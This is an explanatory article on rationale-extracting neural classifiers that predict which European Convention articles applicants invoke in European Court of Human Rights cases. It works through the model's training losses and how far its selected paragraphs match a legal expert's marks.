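# Surface cues in text classifiers that select their own evidence: the case of human rights judgments

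## What are these classifiers asked to do with human rights cases?

A rationale-extracting classifier assigns a label to a document and selects the passages meant to justify that label. When it is trained on cases of the European Court of Human Rights, it can predict the correct article of the European Convention on Human Rights but select paragraphs that a lawyer would not use to support a complaint under that article.

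*Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) attributes part of the mismatch to the models' sensitivity to particular language, such as mentions of illness or of appeals to higher courts. How a complaint reaches the Court and what the applicant has to show help explain why a lawyer would pass over such paragraphs.

### From complaint to judgment

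The Court sits in Strasbourg and hears complaints that a state has breached the Convention. The Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950) allows any person, non-governmental organisation or group of individuals to apply as the victim of a violation. The applicant must first pursue the complaint through the national courts, then apply within four months of the final decision there. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Notes for filling in the application form* (2026), the Court declares more than 90% of the applications it examines inadmissible, which means it rejects them without ruling on the merits.

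For each complaint on the form, applicants must name the article the state violated and explain why the facts amount to a violation. The Court's notes give a model answer under Article 6: civil proceedings over compensation for an injury took unreasonably long, because they ran from January 2002 to April 2012. The two dates are the main support for that complaint, since the injury itself does little to show that the lawsuit took too long.

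Applicants must also attach the national decisions, from the lowest court to the highest, and evidence such as medical reports. They must try the national courts first whatever their complaint, so appeals to higher courts appear in the facts of cases about very different rights.

A single judge can reject a plainly inadmissible application. A committee of three judges handles cases that settled case law already covers, a Chamber of seven hears others, and a Grand Chamber of seventeen takes a small number of exceptional ones. The judges typically examine only the articles that the applicant has invoked, as *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) notes in its account of the procedure. Five provisions come up most often in what follows:

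- Article 2 protects the right to life.
- Article 3 prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment.
- Article 5 protects liberty, by limiting the grounds for arrest and detention and entitling detainees to have a court review them.
- Article 6 guarantees a fair hearing within a reasonable time before an independent and impartial tribunal.
- Article 1 of Protocol 1, a later addition to the Convention, protects property and possessions.

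A judgment usually opens with the procedural history, then gives the facts, the legal reasoning, any award of compensation and the formal holdings (Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues, 2026, *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*). The classifiers discussed here read only the facts, a list of numbered paragraphs in chronological order.

Court staff draft that list of facts while the case is under way and finalise it only after the judges have reached a decision, according to *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022). These staff, known as the Registry, include lawyers, administrators and translators who support the judges (*The Registry*, European Court of Human Rights). The instructions for annotators in *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) warn that the descriptions of facts "are not objective", since the Registry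 has already trimmed them and the government and the applicant have exchanged views on them. *LAR-ECHR* (2024) claims that the judges publish as "facts" only the information that supports their decision. That is probably too strong, since plenty of fact paragraphs support nothing in particular, such as the customary one on where the applicant was born and now lives. Still, "prediction" is a loose word for this work, because the models classify texts that the Court's staff completed knowing the outcome.

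### Allegations and violations

In allegation prediction, the classifier uses the facts of a case to predict which articles the applicant says the state violated. In violation prediction, it uses the facts to predict either whether the Court found a violation of any article or which articles the Court found the state had violated.

If two prisoners both complain under Article 3 about overcrowded cells and only one wins, the correct answer in allegation prediction is the same for both cases, and words like "cell" and "inmates" are strong clues to it. In violation prediction the answers differ, so the classifier needs whatever facts separate the cases, perhaps the floor space per prisoner, and ideally information about what the Court has held about similar prisons before.

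In allegation prediction, a case counts as a positive example for an article if the applicant invoked that article, however the Court later ruled. Santosh and colleagues liken the task to topic classification, the sorting of texts by subject. For example, facts about government surveillance suggest the right to private life, and facts about expropriation suggest the protection of property. Chalkidis and colleagues, who introduced the task, chose it partly because it is easier than predicting the Court's decision. They argue that the facts alone are usually enough to predict the allegations, whereas the decision depends heavily on earlier cases, which are not part of the classifier's input.

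In practice the tasks overlap. When an applicant invokes certain articles, the Court finds a violation so often that a model can do well at violation prediction just by recognising the topic. Santosh and colleagues therefore added a variant in which the model receives both the facts and the list of alleged articles, and predicts only which of those allegations the Court upheld. This is closer to the judges' position, since they know the allegations from the start.

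### The 2021 dataset

Chalkidis and colleagues released a dataset of about 11,000 cases in English for allegation prediction. They used 9,000 for training, 1,000 for development (tuning a model's settings) and 1,000 for the final test. The test cases are the most recent, with rulings from October 2017 to July 2019. They have 25.2 fact paragraphs on average, with a range of 5 to 259.

Each case comes with the articles that the applicant invoked and the articles that the Court found violated, though the 2021 experiments did not use the violations. It also comes with a silver rationale, the set of fact paragraphs that the Court cites in its reasoning. A program collected these by searching the judgments for phrases like "See paragraphs 2 and 4", which takes less work than expert marking but is noisier. In the test set, the silver rationales cover 31% of the paragraphs on average. Fifty of the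 test cases also have a gold rationale, the paragraphs that a legal expert marked as relevant.

The labels cover the 40 articles that a state can violate; the remaining articles deal with matters such as the number of judges. Applicants invoked Article 6 in 5,437 of the training cases, around six in ten, but Article 2 in only 623 and most of the 40 articles in fewer than 100 cases each. In the newer test cases, they invoked Article 6 less often, in about four in ten.

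Some of the labels for the Court's findings are wrong. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, checked the cases labelled as non-violations in two datasets. In a 2019 dataset built for violation prediction, only 652 of the 3,549 training cases with that label were genuine non-violations. Most of the others were inadmissible applications that the Court had never decided on the merits. In the 2021 dataset, 726 of 762 were genuine. The other 36 are errors about what the Court found, so they do not affect the allegation labels.

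Allegation prediction is a "multi-label" task, meaning that a case can carry several labels at once. For each case, the classifier gives 40 yes-or-no answers, one per article. In the test set, the correct answer is "yes" for an average of 1.7 articles per case. Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that always answered "no" would be right about 96% of the time.

Researchers use a score called F1 instead. Suppose that 100 applicants invoked Article 3, and that a classifier names Article 3 in 80 cases, 60 of them correctly. Its precision $P$, the share of its "yes" answers that are correct, is 60/80, or 0.75. Its recall $R$, the share of the true allegations that it caught, is 60/100, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

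$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

Papers often write this as 67. The program that always answers "no" scores zero because it catches nothing. For a whole dataset, Chalkidis and colleagues report micro-F1, which pools the answers for all articles, so common articles such as Article 6 count most.

Their scores for single articles fit the comparison with topic classification rather well. A model that read all the facts reached an F1 of 77.9 on the protection of property after 1,558 training cases. On Article 13, the right to an effective remedy before a national authority, it reached only 29.2 after 1,665 training cases, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the lower score. The study's legal expert pointed out that applicants invoke articles like 13 in a variety of situations, many of which depend on procedural technicalities. Property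 cases tend to have a recognisable subject, while cases about a missing remedy can be about nearly anything.

The models come close to a specialist where the subject is recognisable. On the 50 cases with gold rationales, which the researchers limited to Articles 2, 3, 5 and 6, their best model scored a micro-F1 of 87.6. The legal expert, who also had only the facts, scored 92.3. In a few cases, the expert erred by naming an article that the applicant had not invoked. The expert explained that applicants often hold back a complaint they cannot prove, for instance when they have no documents to show that torture took place. The label therefore records a choice by the applicant and a lawyer that the facts do not fully determine.

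### On topic, but no support

A rationale is the part of the input text, here usually whole paragraphs, that a system presents as the justification for a model's prediction. Suppose that an applicant complains under Article 3 that police officers beat him during questioning, and that the facts include this invented paragraph:

> 14. On 3 March 2011 the prison doctor examined the applicant, noted that he had suffered from asthma since childhood and renewed his prescription.

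The paragraph is on topic because it concerns the health of a man in custody, but it supports no complaint, since nobody hurt the applicant and he got his medicine. If the doctor had instead recorded fresh bruises on the morning after the questioning, the words "doctor" and "examined" would appear in a paragraph that a lawyer would cite.

A surface cue is a word or feature of the text that a model uses because it tends to occur with a label, whether or not it supports that label in law. "Prison doctor" could become one if applicants who invoke Article 3 mention prison doctors more often than other applicants do. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and a label that gives no legal reason for the label. The link may be real in the data, and a classifier that relies on it may usually get the label right, so a good F1 score cannot rule out a spurious correlation.

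Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's prediction depends on, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader, here a lawyer. If the prediction of Article 3 depends on paragraph 14, then that paragraph is a faithful but implausible explanation. A system might also give a plausible but unfaithful one, displaying the paragraph about the beating when the word "doctor" had determined the prediction. That risk is greatest with post-hoc explanations, which researchers compute after training for models not built to select a rationale. A rationale-extracting classifier is supposed to avoid it by predicting the label from the paragraphs it selects. When such a model selects a poor paragraph, the explanation may be correctly showing that the prediction rests on a poor reason.

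### Intended uses

Chalkidis and colleagues thought such models could help applicants identify which violations the facts of their case support. They also hoped to help judges find the relevant facts faster, and researchers find earlier cases with similar allegations. They said they wanted to support human experts, not to build a "robot" lawyer or judge. They treated the task mainly as a test-bed for rationale extraction.

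The label is nearly useless to a judge, because the application already lists the articles allegedly violated. Only the selected paragraphs could save a judge time. The label is more useful to an applicant, who must then explain on the form why the facts amount to a violation, and a paragraph like the one about asthma would not help with that. The models also learned from facts that Court staff had edited, while an applicant starts from a personal account and a pile of documents. Santosh and colleagues cite earlier research which found that forecasting outcomes from texts written before the decision is harder than classifying finished judgments, so the test scores may well overstate how useful the models would be to applicants.

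The European Court of Human Rights now expects some applicants to use AI. In its 2026 notes, it tells them that they remain fully responsible for what they submit and advises them to check that any facts and arguments from such tools are accurate, relevant and complete. Researchers now also give large language models the task of pairing an answer with numbered paragraphs. The prompt in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) asks a model to forecast whether a state violated Article 10, on freedom of expression, and to write an assessment of up to 1,000 words that cites the fact paragraphs by number. It also instructs the model to focus only on information relevant to that question.

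## How does the model choose its paragraphs?

The model of Chalkidis and colleagues adapts a design from *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), which splits a text classifier into two neural networks. One network, the generator, selects some of the words in a text, and the other, the encoder, makes the prediction from only those words. The two networks train together using only the labels of the prediction task, without any labels showing which words to select.

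### The 2016 design

The main test used beer reviews, in which people had written a text and rated the beer's appearance, smell and palate. The system had to predict the ratings and show the words behind them. Training minimised this cost:

$$\lVert \text{enc}(z,x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

Here $x$ is the review, $y$ holds the true ratings, and $z$ is a list with a 1 for each selected word and a 0 for every other word. The first term is the squared error of the predicted ratings. The second term counts the selected words, which keeps the selection short. The third counts the switches between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases over scattered words. The researchers set the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ by hand.

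Of the words selected for the beer's appearance, 96.3% came from sentences that human annotators had marked as about appearance. The figure was 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. An alternative that ranked words by attention weights, which set how much a network emphasises each input, reached 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3% respectively.

This test only checked whether a word came from a sentence on the right subject. Being on topic is nearly enough for beer reviews, but not for human rights cases. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) points out that each aspect of a beer often gets a single sentence with a clear opinion, so a generator can find that sentence from the topic of its words.

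In the beer reviews that Lei and colleagues used, people who liked a beer's smell tended to like its taste too, and the ratings of different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%. Since this could confuse the model, they trained it for each aspect on a subset of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings were less correlated. Chalkidis and colleagues did not filter their training cases this way.

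In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe the 2016 framework and its descendants as still among the mainstream ways of making language classifiers interpretable. Part of the appeal is what they call "certification of exclusion", meaning that text outside the selection cannot have contributed to the prediction because the predictor never received it. The 2021 model keeps the two-part idea but weakens this guarantee.

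### From paragraphs to probabilities

Take an invented case with ten fact paragraphs. The applicant complains under Article 3 that police officers beat him, and under Article 5 that no court reviewed his detention. Paragraph 3 describes the beating and paragraph 4 the bruises. In paragraph 7 a prison doctor renews his asthma prescription, and in paragraph 9 he appeals to a higher court about a fine. The model processes the case as follows:

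1. BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers), encodes each paragraph separately. Chalkidis and colleagues used a small version that had been pre-trained on legal text. At this point the vector for paragraph 7 depends only on the words of paragraph 7.
2. Two further Transformer layers process the ten vectors together. A Transformer is a type of network, BERT being one, that updates each vector using information from all the others. The vector for paragraph 7 can now reflect the fact that paragraph 3 describes a beating.
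3. Two separate projections, which are small learned layers, turn each paragraph's vector into one version for selection and another for classification.
4. From the selection version, the model computes a score $a_i$ between 0 and 1 for paragraph $i$. If the score is above 0.5, the model keeps the paragraph ($z_i = 1$). Otherwise it drops the paragraph ($z_i = 0$) by replacing its classification vector with zeros.
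5. Max-pooling merges the vectors into one for the whole case, by taking the largest number at each position. Merging (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) with (0.7, 0.3, 0.4) gives (0.7, 0.9, 0.4).
6. A final layer turns the merged vector into 40 probabilities, one for each article.

The list of ones and zeros from step 4 is called a mask. Lei and colleagues masked single words, while the 2021 model keeps or drops whole paragraphs. The memory of a single graphics card limited the input to 50 paragraphs of 256 words each, which is enough for the average case but not for the longest ones.

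The cut-off at 0.5 makes training difficult. A neural network learns by gradient descent. The training program calculates whether a slight increase in each of the network's internal numbers would raise or lower the error, then adjusts the number a little. Raising a paragraph's score from 0.30 to 0.31 changes nothing, because the paragraph is still excluded. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives the program no information about which scores to raise.

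Lei and colleagues had dealt with the same problem by sampling. Their generator produced probabilities, the program used them to draw a few selections at random, and training made the selections with low loss more likely. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, describe this kind of training as having high variance and being very sensitive to its settings.

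Chalkidis and colleagues used a simpler trick from *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). The model applies the threshold when it makes a prediction, but the training program ignores the threshold when it computes gradients, as if $z_i$ equalled $a_i$. If paragraph 4 scores 0.48, the model leaves it out of the prediction. When the gradient indicates that including more of paragraph 4 would reduce the error, the program still raises its score, perhaps to 0.51 after a few more rounds, and the model then selects it. These gradients are approximate because they belong to a smoother function than the one the model computes.

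### One selection for every article

The model selects one set of paragraphs per case, however many articles it predicts. If it keeps paragraphs 3, 4, 7 and 9 and predicts Articles 3 and 5, a reader cannot tell which paragraphs support which article. The merged vector does not show this either, because max-pooling discards the record of which paragraph supplied which number. Chalkidis and colleagues print examples in which the same highlighted paragraphs are used for two articles.

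It is hard to judge whether a paragraph is relevant because the answer depends on which article is at issue. A lawyer thinking about Article 3 may consider it a mistake for the model to select a paragraph about the length of a detention, when that paragraph is the best evidence for Article 5. This problem is common because applicants often invoke more than one article.

Chang and colleagues had already criticised making "a single overall selection", which mixes evidence for different outcomes. Their system trains a separate generator for each candidate label to find text that supports that label, whether or not the label is correct. Given a beer review with a positive rating for appearance, it highlighted praise for the foam as evidence for "positive" and a complaint about a watery body as evidence for "negative". Separate selections make it easier to see which text the system treats as support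 for each label.

Training a separate model for each of the 40 articles would take a lot of computation. *MARE* (2024) avoids this for reviews with several aspects by using one model to produce a rationale and a prediction for every aspect at once. A human rights version could show paragraphs 3 and 4 for Article 3 and a different set for Article 5.

### What a selected paragraph carries

The model applies the mask in step 4, after information has already passed between the paragraphs in step 2. When the model drops paragraph 3, it removes that paragraph's own vector, but information about the beating may remain in the vectors for paragraphs 4 and 7. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge "some information leak".

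Jain and colleagues describe the general problem for words. Once a network has put words into context, the vector at one position may encode information from any other position, so a high score there does not show that the word itself was important. They therefore train the parts separately. An ordinary classifier first supplies importance scores for the words, an extractor uses the scores to cut out a snippet, and a new classifier learns to predict labels from the raw text of the snippets alone. The new classifier therefore gets no information from the text that was left out.

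In the 2021 model, selection and classification share the same encoder. Chalkidis and colleagues tried two independent encoders in preliminary experiments and found that the shared one classified about as well and gave better rationales. Sharing was a reasonable choice, but it makes a strange selection harder to interpret. If the model keeps the asthma paragraph and predicts Article 3, we can't tell from the selection whether the prediction came from the words "prison doctor" or from information about the beating in paragraph 3 that the encoder had mixed into the asthma paragraph's vector.

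*MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) describes a more recent model that avoids both the leak and the shared selection. The model cuts a long document into overlapping excerpts of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and encodes each one separately, with no later layers to mix them. In the main version, each label's score comes from the excerpt that scores highest for that label. In the invented case, such a model would select one excerpt for Article 3 and one for Article 5, and each excerpt's score would depend only on the text inside it.

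Cadigan and colleagues did not test this design on human rights cases. On EU legal acts with more than 4,000 possible labels, it had a micro-F1 of 69.2, against 73.1 for an ordinary BERT classifier, although they had to cut the excerpts to 64 tokens because there were so many labels. The design also assumes that one passage is enough to decide a label. That might work for a complaint about a beating, but it fits less well with a complaint that proceedings took too long, where the start and end dates may be many paragraphs apart.

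### What training rewards

Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called a loss. A loss that only penalizes wrong predictions does little to make the model leave paragraphs out, so Chalkidis and colleagues combined it with several other losses that concern the selection.

The classification loss $L_p$ is binary cross-entropy, which penalises the model for each article according to how little probability it gave to the correct answer. If the applicant invoked Article 3 and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the penalty is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.11. At a probability of 0.2, the penalty would be about 1.61.

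**Sparsity.** The sparsity loss keeps the selection near a target size:

$$L_s = \left| T - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i \right|$$

$N$ is the number of paragraphs and $T$ is the target share. The target of about 30% comes from the silver rationales, the paragraphs that the Court itself cites. In the invented case the model keeps four paragraphs out of ten, so the loss is $|0.3 - 0.4| = 0.1$. The loss would also be 0.1 if the model kept only two, since the formula penalises selections that are too small as well as too large. Chang and colleagues had used the same kind of target, whereas the 2016 penalty grew with every extra word.

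This loss greatly reduces the number of paragraphs the model keeps, which was about 90% without it. When a selection is too large, the gradient of $L_s$ pushes down all ten scores $a_i$ equally, whatever the paragraphs contain, so the other losses determine which paragraphs stay.

**Continuity.** The continuity loss comes from the 2016 design and measures how often the mask switches between keeping and dropping:

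$$L_c = \frac{\text{number of switches}}{N-1}$$

Keeping paragraphs 3, 4, 7 and 9 involves six switches across nine neighbouring pairs, so the loss is 6/9, or 0.67. Keeping paragraphs 3 to 6 involves only two, so the loss is 0.22.

The continuity loss, which encourages the model to select adjacent pieces of text, makes sense for single words, because a reader can do little with "yellow" and "no" taken from different sentences. But a fact paragraph in a judgment is readable by itself. The facts are also in chronological order, so unrelated events may separate an assault from the medical report that confirms it. Chalkidis and colleagues expected the loss not to help with paragraphs, and set its weight to zero after finding in their experiments that it didn't.

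The comprehensiveness loss is meant to keep the model from leaving out important evidence. It comes from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, which describes a failure called degeneration. For example, a generator might infer the correct label from the full text, then select the first word for one label and the last word for the other. The predictor could then get every answer right by detecting which of the two words it received. The selection would be short and sufficient for the prediction, but it would explain nothing, because all the real evidence would be in the text the generator discarded.

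The solution was to make a prediction from the discarded part as well, and to require that it be worse:

$$L_g = \max(L_p - L_p^c + h,\ 0)$$

$L_p^c$ is the classification loss when the model uses the complement, meaning everything outside the selection, and $h$ is a margin the researchers choose. If $L_p$ is 0.2, $L_p^c$ is 0.5 and $h$ is 0.4, then $L_g$ is 0.1, because the complement's loss is only 0.3 higher, which is 0.1 short of the margin.

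Chalkidis and colleagues found this form hard to use with 40 articles. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, some articles are far more common than others, and some are easier to predict, so it is unclear what a sensible margin would be. They tried a version that compares probabilities instead. For an article that the applicant invoked, its contribution is

$$\hat{y}^c - \hat{y} + h$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the probability from the selection and $\hat{y}^c$ the probability from the complement. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 and a margin of 0.3, this comes to 0.2. For an article that the applicant did not invoke, the two probabilities swap places. The loss is the average over all the articles.

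Another version needs no margin. It compares the merged vector for the selection, $D$, with the merged vector for the complement, $D^c$:

$$L_g = |\cos(D, D^c)|$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so this version trains the model to make the two halves of the case as different as possible.

Chalkidis and colleagues warn that this loss is easy to confuse with an evaluation score also called "comprehensiveness". The loss is part of training, whereas researchers compute the score afterwards to measure how far a predicted probability falls when they remove the selected text.

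**Singularity.** A selection can beat its complement without being the best one available. If a lawyer would cite three paragraphs and the model keeps two of them, the two may well support a better prediction than whatever is left. Chalkidis and colleagues introduced the singularity loss to make the comparison harder. For each case, in each pass through the training data, the program draws a random selection of the target size, and the model's own selection has to beat it:

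$$L_r = \gamma \, L_g(z, z^r), \qquad \gamma = 1 - \cos(z, z^r)$$

Here $z^r$ is the random mask, and $L_g(z, z^r)$ is any version of the comprehensiveness loss with the random selection in place of the complement. The weight $\gamma$ allows for overlap between the two selections. Suppose that the model now keeps paragraphs 3, 4 and 7, and that the random draw gives 2, 4 and 10. They share one paragraph, so

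$$\cos(z, z^r) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}\sqrt{3}} = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{2}{3}$$

If the draw had matched the model's selection exactly, $\gamma$ would be 0 and the comparison would not count, because it would compare the selection with itself. With no overlap, $\gamma$ would be 1.

The total loss adds everything up:

$$L = L_p + \lambda_s L_s + \lambda_c L_c + \lambda_g (L_g + L_p^c) + \lambda_r (L_r + L_p^r)$$

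$L_p^r$ is the classification loss for the random selection, and each $\lambda$ is a weight that the researchers tune. Without $L_p^c$ and $L_p^r$, the model could do well on each comparison by predicting poorly from the complement and from random paragraphs, rather than by making a better selection.

None of these losses measures legal relevance. The classification loss depends on whether the model predicts the right articles, and the sparsity and continuity losses depend on how many paragraphs it keeps and where they are. The comprehensiveness and singularity losses compare selections by how well they predict the same labels, or by how different their vectors are. If mentions of a prison doctor make Article 3 easier to predict, then keeping the asthma paragraph can lower the total loss. The only drawback is that it takes one of about three places, so a paragraph with real evidence has to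 be a better predictor to displace it.

Lei and colleagues deliberately trained without marked rationales, since most practical applications have none. Chalkidis and colleagues also trained a variant that used the silver rationales as an extra signal, which brings in a noisy version of the Court's own view of what matters.

### What selection costs in accuracy

On the full test set, a version of the model that masks nothing had a micro-F1 of 73.7. The model trained with the singularity loss scored 72.8, so learning to select paragraphs seems to have lowered its score by less than one point.

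However, both of those scores are for the entire input. When the model with the singularity loss classified from only its selected paragraphs, its micro-F1 was 70.5, which is 3.2 points below the model that masks nothing. This figure is fairer if the displayed paragraphs are meant to account for the prediction. The drop is still small given that the model discarded roughly 70% of the paragraphs, although the context layers may have passed on some of their content.

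## How closely do its choices match a lawyer's?

Chalkidis and colleagues compared the model's selections with gold rationales, which a legal expert marked in 50 test cases, and silver rationales, which a program collected from the Court's own citations. In the expert's 50 cases, the best model selected a little over half of the marked paragraphs on average, compared with about a third for random selection.

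### What the expert marked

According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for the ECtHR cases dataset*, the expert was Dimitris Tsarapatsanis, a lecturer at York Law School. He also co-authored the study. The 50 cases have about 15 to 35 fact paragraphs each and involve only Articles 2, 3, 5 and 6. For each case, he read the facts, named the articles the applicant should have argued, and marked the paragraphs that "clearly" indicate a complaint under those articles.

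The marks therefore follow the expert's own list of articles. When he named an article that the applicant had not invoked, the gold rationale could include evidence for a label that counts as wrong in allegation prediction. This can't have happened often, since his lists closely matched the applicants'.

The dataset stores one list of gold paragraphs per case, with no record of which paragraph supports which article. The model also makes one selection per case, so the two can be matched, but the comparison is lenient. If the model predicts only Article 3 and selects a paragraph about unlawful detention that the expert marked for Article 5, the choice counts as correct.

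The sample is also easier than the full test set. It leaves out very long cases and harder articles such as 13, and the best model predicted the articles much more accurately on it. How well the model's selections would match a lawyer's in harder cases is unknown, and the match could easily be worse.

All the gold marks come from one person. Another lawyer might have marked different paragraphs, since the two experts in *From Dissonance to Insights* agreed only weakly when they marked the same cases.

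### What the Court cited

Chalkidis and colleagues collected silver rationales from the judges' numbered references to the facts. These rationales cover 24% of the paragraphs in the training cases and about 30% in the development and test cases.

Despite these averages, some selections are small. In an example on the dataset card, about a poem in a newspaper and the lawsuit that followed, the facts run from paragraph 8 to paragraph 41, but the silver rationale contains only one of those 34 paragraphs. A search for citations can miss facts because a judge can rely on a fact without citing its paragraph number.

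Silver and gold rationales also differ in purpose. The expert looked for facts that indicate a complaint, while the judges cite facts to decide whether the complaint succeeds. Suppose the invented prisoner's case, in which police officers beat him during questioning, included a paragraph saying that a prosecutor opened an investigation the next day. The Court might well cite that paragraph in the state's favour, but a lawyer looking for signs of an Article 3 complaint could reasonably leave it out. The dataset card accordingly recommends the silver rationales for both allegation prediction and violation prediction, but the gold ones only for allegation prediction.

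### Scoring a selection

One way to score a selection is F1, with the paragraphs that the expert marked as the correct answers.

The main score is R-precision. If the expert marked $k$ paragraphs, and $r$ of them are among the $k$ paragraphs that the model scored highest, then

$$\text{R-precision} = \frac{r}{k}$$

In the invented case with ten paragraphs, the model selected paragraphs 3, 4, 7 and 9. Suppose the expert marked 3, 4 and 6, so $k$ is 3. If the model's three highest scores went to paragraphs 7, 3 and 4, two of the three are gold and the R-precision is 2/3, or 67%. If the highest scores went to 7, 9 and 3, the R-precision falls to 33%. F1 is 0.57 either way because it ignores the order of the scores. Two of the four selected paragraphs are gold, and the model selected two of the three gold paragraphs.

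R-precision comes from research on search engines. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* explains its advantage over a fixed cut-off such as the top 20 results. If only 8 relevant documents exist, even a perfect search engine has a precision of 0.4 at 20, but its R-precision is 1. Because the cut-off equals the number of relevant items, it is fairer to average the score over many searches, or over many court cases. Precision and recall at this cut-off both equal $r/k$.

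The model's sparsity target interferes with this advantage, because training pushes the model to select about 30% of the paragraphs, however many the expert marked. *Knežević v. Croatia*, one of the examples that Chalkidis and colleagues print, has 15 fact paragraphs. The expert marked ten of them and the model selected five. Even if all five were correct, the R-precision would be 5/10, or 0.50. F1 would be higher, at 0.67, because it also takes into account precision, which would be perfect.

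More generally, if the expert marked a share $g$ of the paragraphs and the model selects a smaller share $T$, the highest possible R-precision is $T/g$. How much this lowers scores depends on the share the expert usually marked, which can be estimated roughly from the score of a random ranking. When a program ranks all $N$ paragraphs at random, each of the top $k$ has a $k/N$ chance of being gold, so the expected R-precision is the share of paragraphs that the expert marked. Santosh and colleagues, who later used the same 50 cases, got 36.7 for a random ranking, so the expert probably marked a little over a third of the paragraphs on average. *Knežević*, where he marked two thirds, is an extreme case, and the cap is usually milder.

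### Agreement on the 50 cases

These are the average R-precision scores that Chalkidis and colleagues report against the gold rationales:

| Method | R-precision |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 35.1 |
| Model with the sparsity loss only | 51.9 |
| Model with silver supervision | 51.4 |
| Model with the singularity loss | 53.6 |

The best model is 18.5 points above chance, and full agreement with the expert would be 64.9 points above it. The model thus covers about 28% of the distance:

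$$\frac{53.6 - 35.1}{100 - 35.1} \approx 0.285$$

Because of the cap, this understates how well the model chose. In a case with 20 paragraphs, where the expert marked seven and the model selected six, perfect choices would score 6/7, or 86%. If 86% were the maximum in every case, the model would have covered about 37% of the distance to it. The true maximum may be somewhat lower, since the share of marked paragraphs varies from case to case, but most of the shortfall would remain.

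Results without a cap support this. Santosh and colleagues ranked every paragraph by an importance score, so the number of gold paragraphs did not limit their R-precision. Their best model for allegation prediction still reached only 44.8 on the same cases. The comparison is loose because the model's design differs in other ways too, but it shows that removing the cap does not guarantee close agreement.

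The sparsity-only model already achieves most of the gain over chance. It was trained only to predict the articles and to keep its selection near the target size, and it scored 16.8 points above random selection. So the classification task teaches the model something about legal relevance. The singularity loss, which makes the model's selection compete with random ones, added another 1.7 points. If each case had ten gold paragraphs, that would be about one more correct paragraph in every six cases.

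With only 50 cases, a difference of that size could be luck. Santosh and colleagues give standard errors of about 3 points for their averages on this set. Two models tested on the same cases share some of that uncertainty, so comparing them is more precise than those errors suggest. Even so, the evidence that the singularity model beats the sparsity-only model is weak, and much weaker than the evidence that both beat chance.

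### Training on the Court's citations

Silver supervision uses the paragraphs the Court cited as a training signal. Chalkidis and colleagues added a penalty equal to the average difference between the model's mask and the silver mask. If the masks differ on three of ten paragraphs, the penalty is 0.3. Unlike the sparsity loss, this penalty depends on which paragraphs the model keeps as well as how many.

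The supervised model scored 51.4 against the gold rationales, about the same as the sparsity-only model, even though it was also trained on the silver rationales. Noise in the silver rationales may be part of the reason, because training penalises the model for keeping a relevant paragraph that the judges used without citing. The different purposes of the two sets of rationales may also matter, since a model could get better at finding what the Court cites without getting closer to what the expert marked.

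The silver rationales are more useful for comparing methods. Ranking the methods by average R-precision gives the same order with silver rationales as with gold ones, apart from one tie. The rankings by F1 do not fully match. The gold scores of the three trained models in the table are within 2.2 points of each other, so the matching order could partly be a coincidence. The result is still encouraging for researchers who can't pay a lawyer to mark hundreds of cases.

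*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, a recent study that Chalkidis co-authored, similarly compares the paragraphs that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cited with those the Court cited, in 22 cases about freedom of expression. The model cited about 21 paragraphs per case and the Court about 13. GPT-5.4 found 81% to 86% of the Court-cited paragraphs in its input, and never cited a paragraph number that did not exist. But its F1 was only 0.51 to 0.53, depending on the prompt, because it also cited many paragraphs that the Court did not.

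The 2021 model has the opposite constraint, since it must leave out most paragraphs even when the expert marked more than it can select. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because GPT-5.4 was given the article at issue and had to argue whether the state had violated it, and its citations were scored against the Court's instead of an expert's marks. Still, a model can clearly reach high recall by citing a lot, so high recall is weak evidence that it can tell the important facts from the rest.

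### Closer on labels than on reasons

In naming the articles, the best model came within five points of the expert, with a micro-F1 of 87.6 against his 92.3.

These scores do not directly measure how often the model and the expert named the same articles, because both use the real allegations as the reference. They do set a minimum, however. Micro-F1 measures the overlap between two sets, here sets of case-and-article pairs such as "case 12, Article 3". An F1 of $F$, written as a fraction, corresponds to a Jaccard index of

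$$J = \frac{F}{2-F}$$

which is the number of pairs in both sets divided by the number in either. This gives about 0.857 for the expert and 0.779 for the model. The Jaccard distance, $1-J$, behaves like an ordinary distance: going from the expert to the model directly can't be longer than going by way of the real allegations. Those two steps are 0.143 and 0.221, so the distance between the expert and the model is at most 0.364. Converted back, the F1 between their lists of articles must be at least about 78, and it may be much higher.

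Agreement on the paragraphs is considerably lower, at 53.6. The two numbers can't be compared precisely, because R-precision and F1 are different measures with different chance levels, and the sparsity cap affects only the paragraphs. But the model clearly approaches the expert's performance in naming the articles, while its paragraph selections are closer to random choice than to full agreement with him. Its labels therefore give far too favourable an impression of how closely its selections match his.

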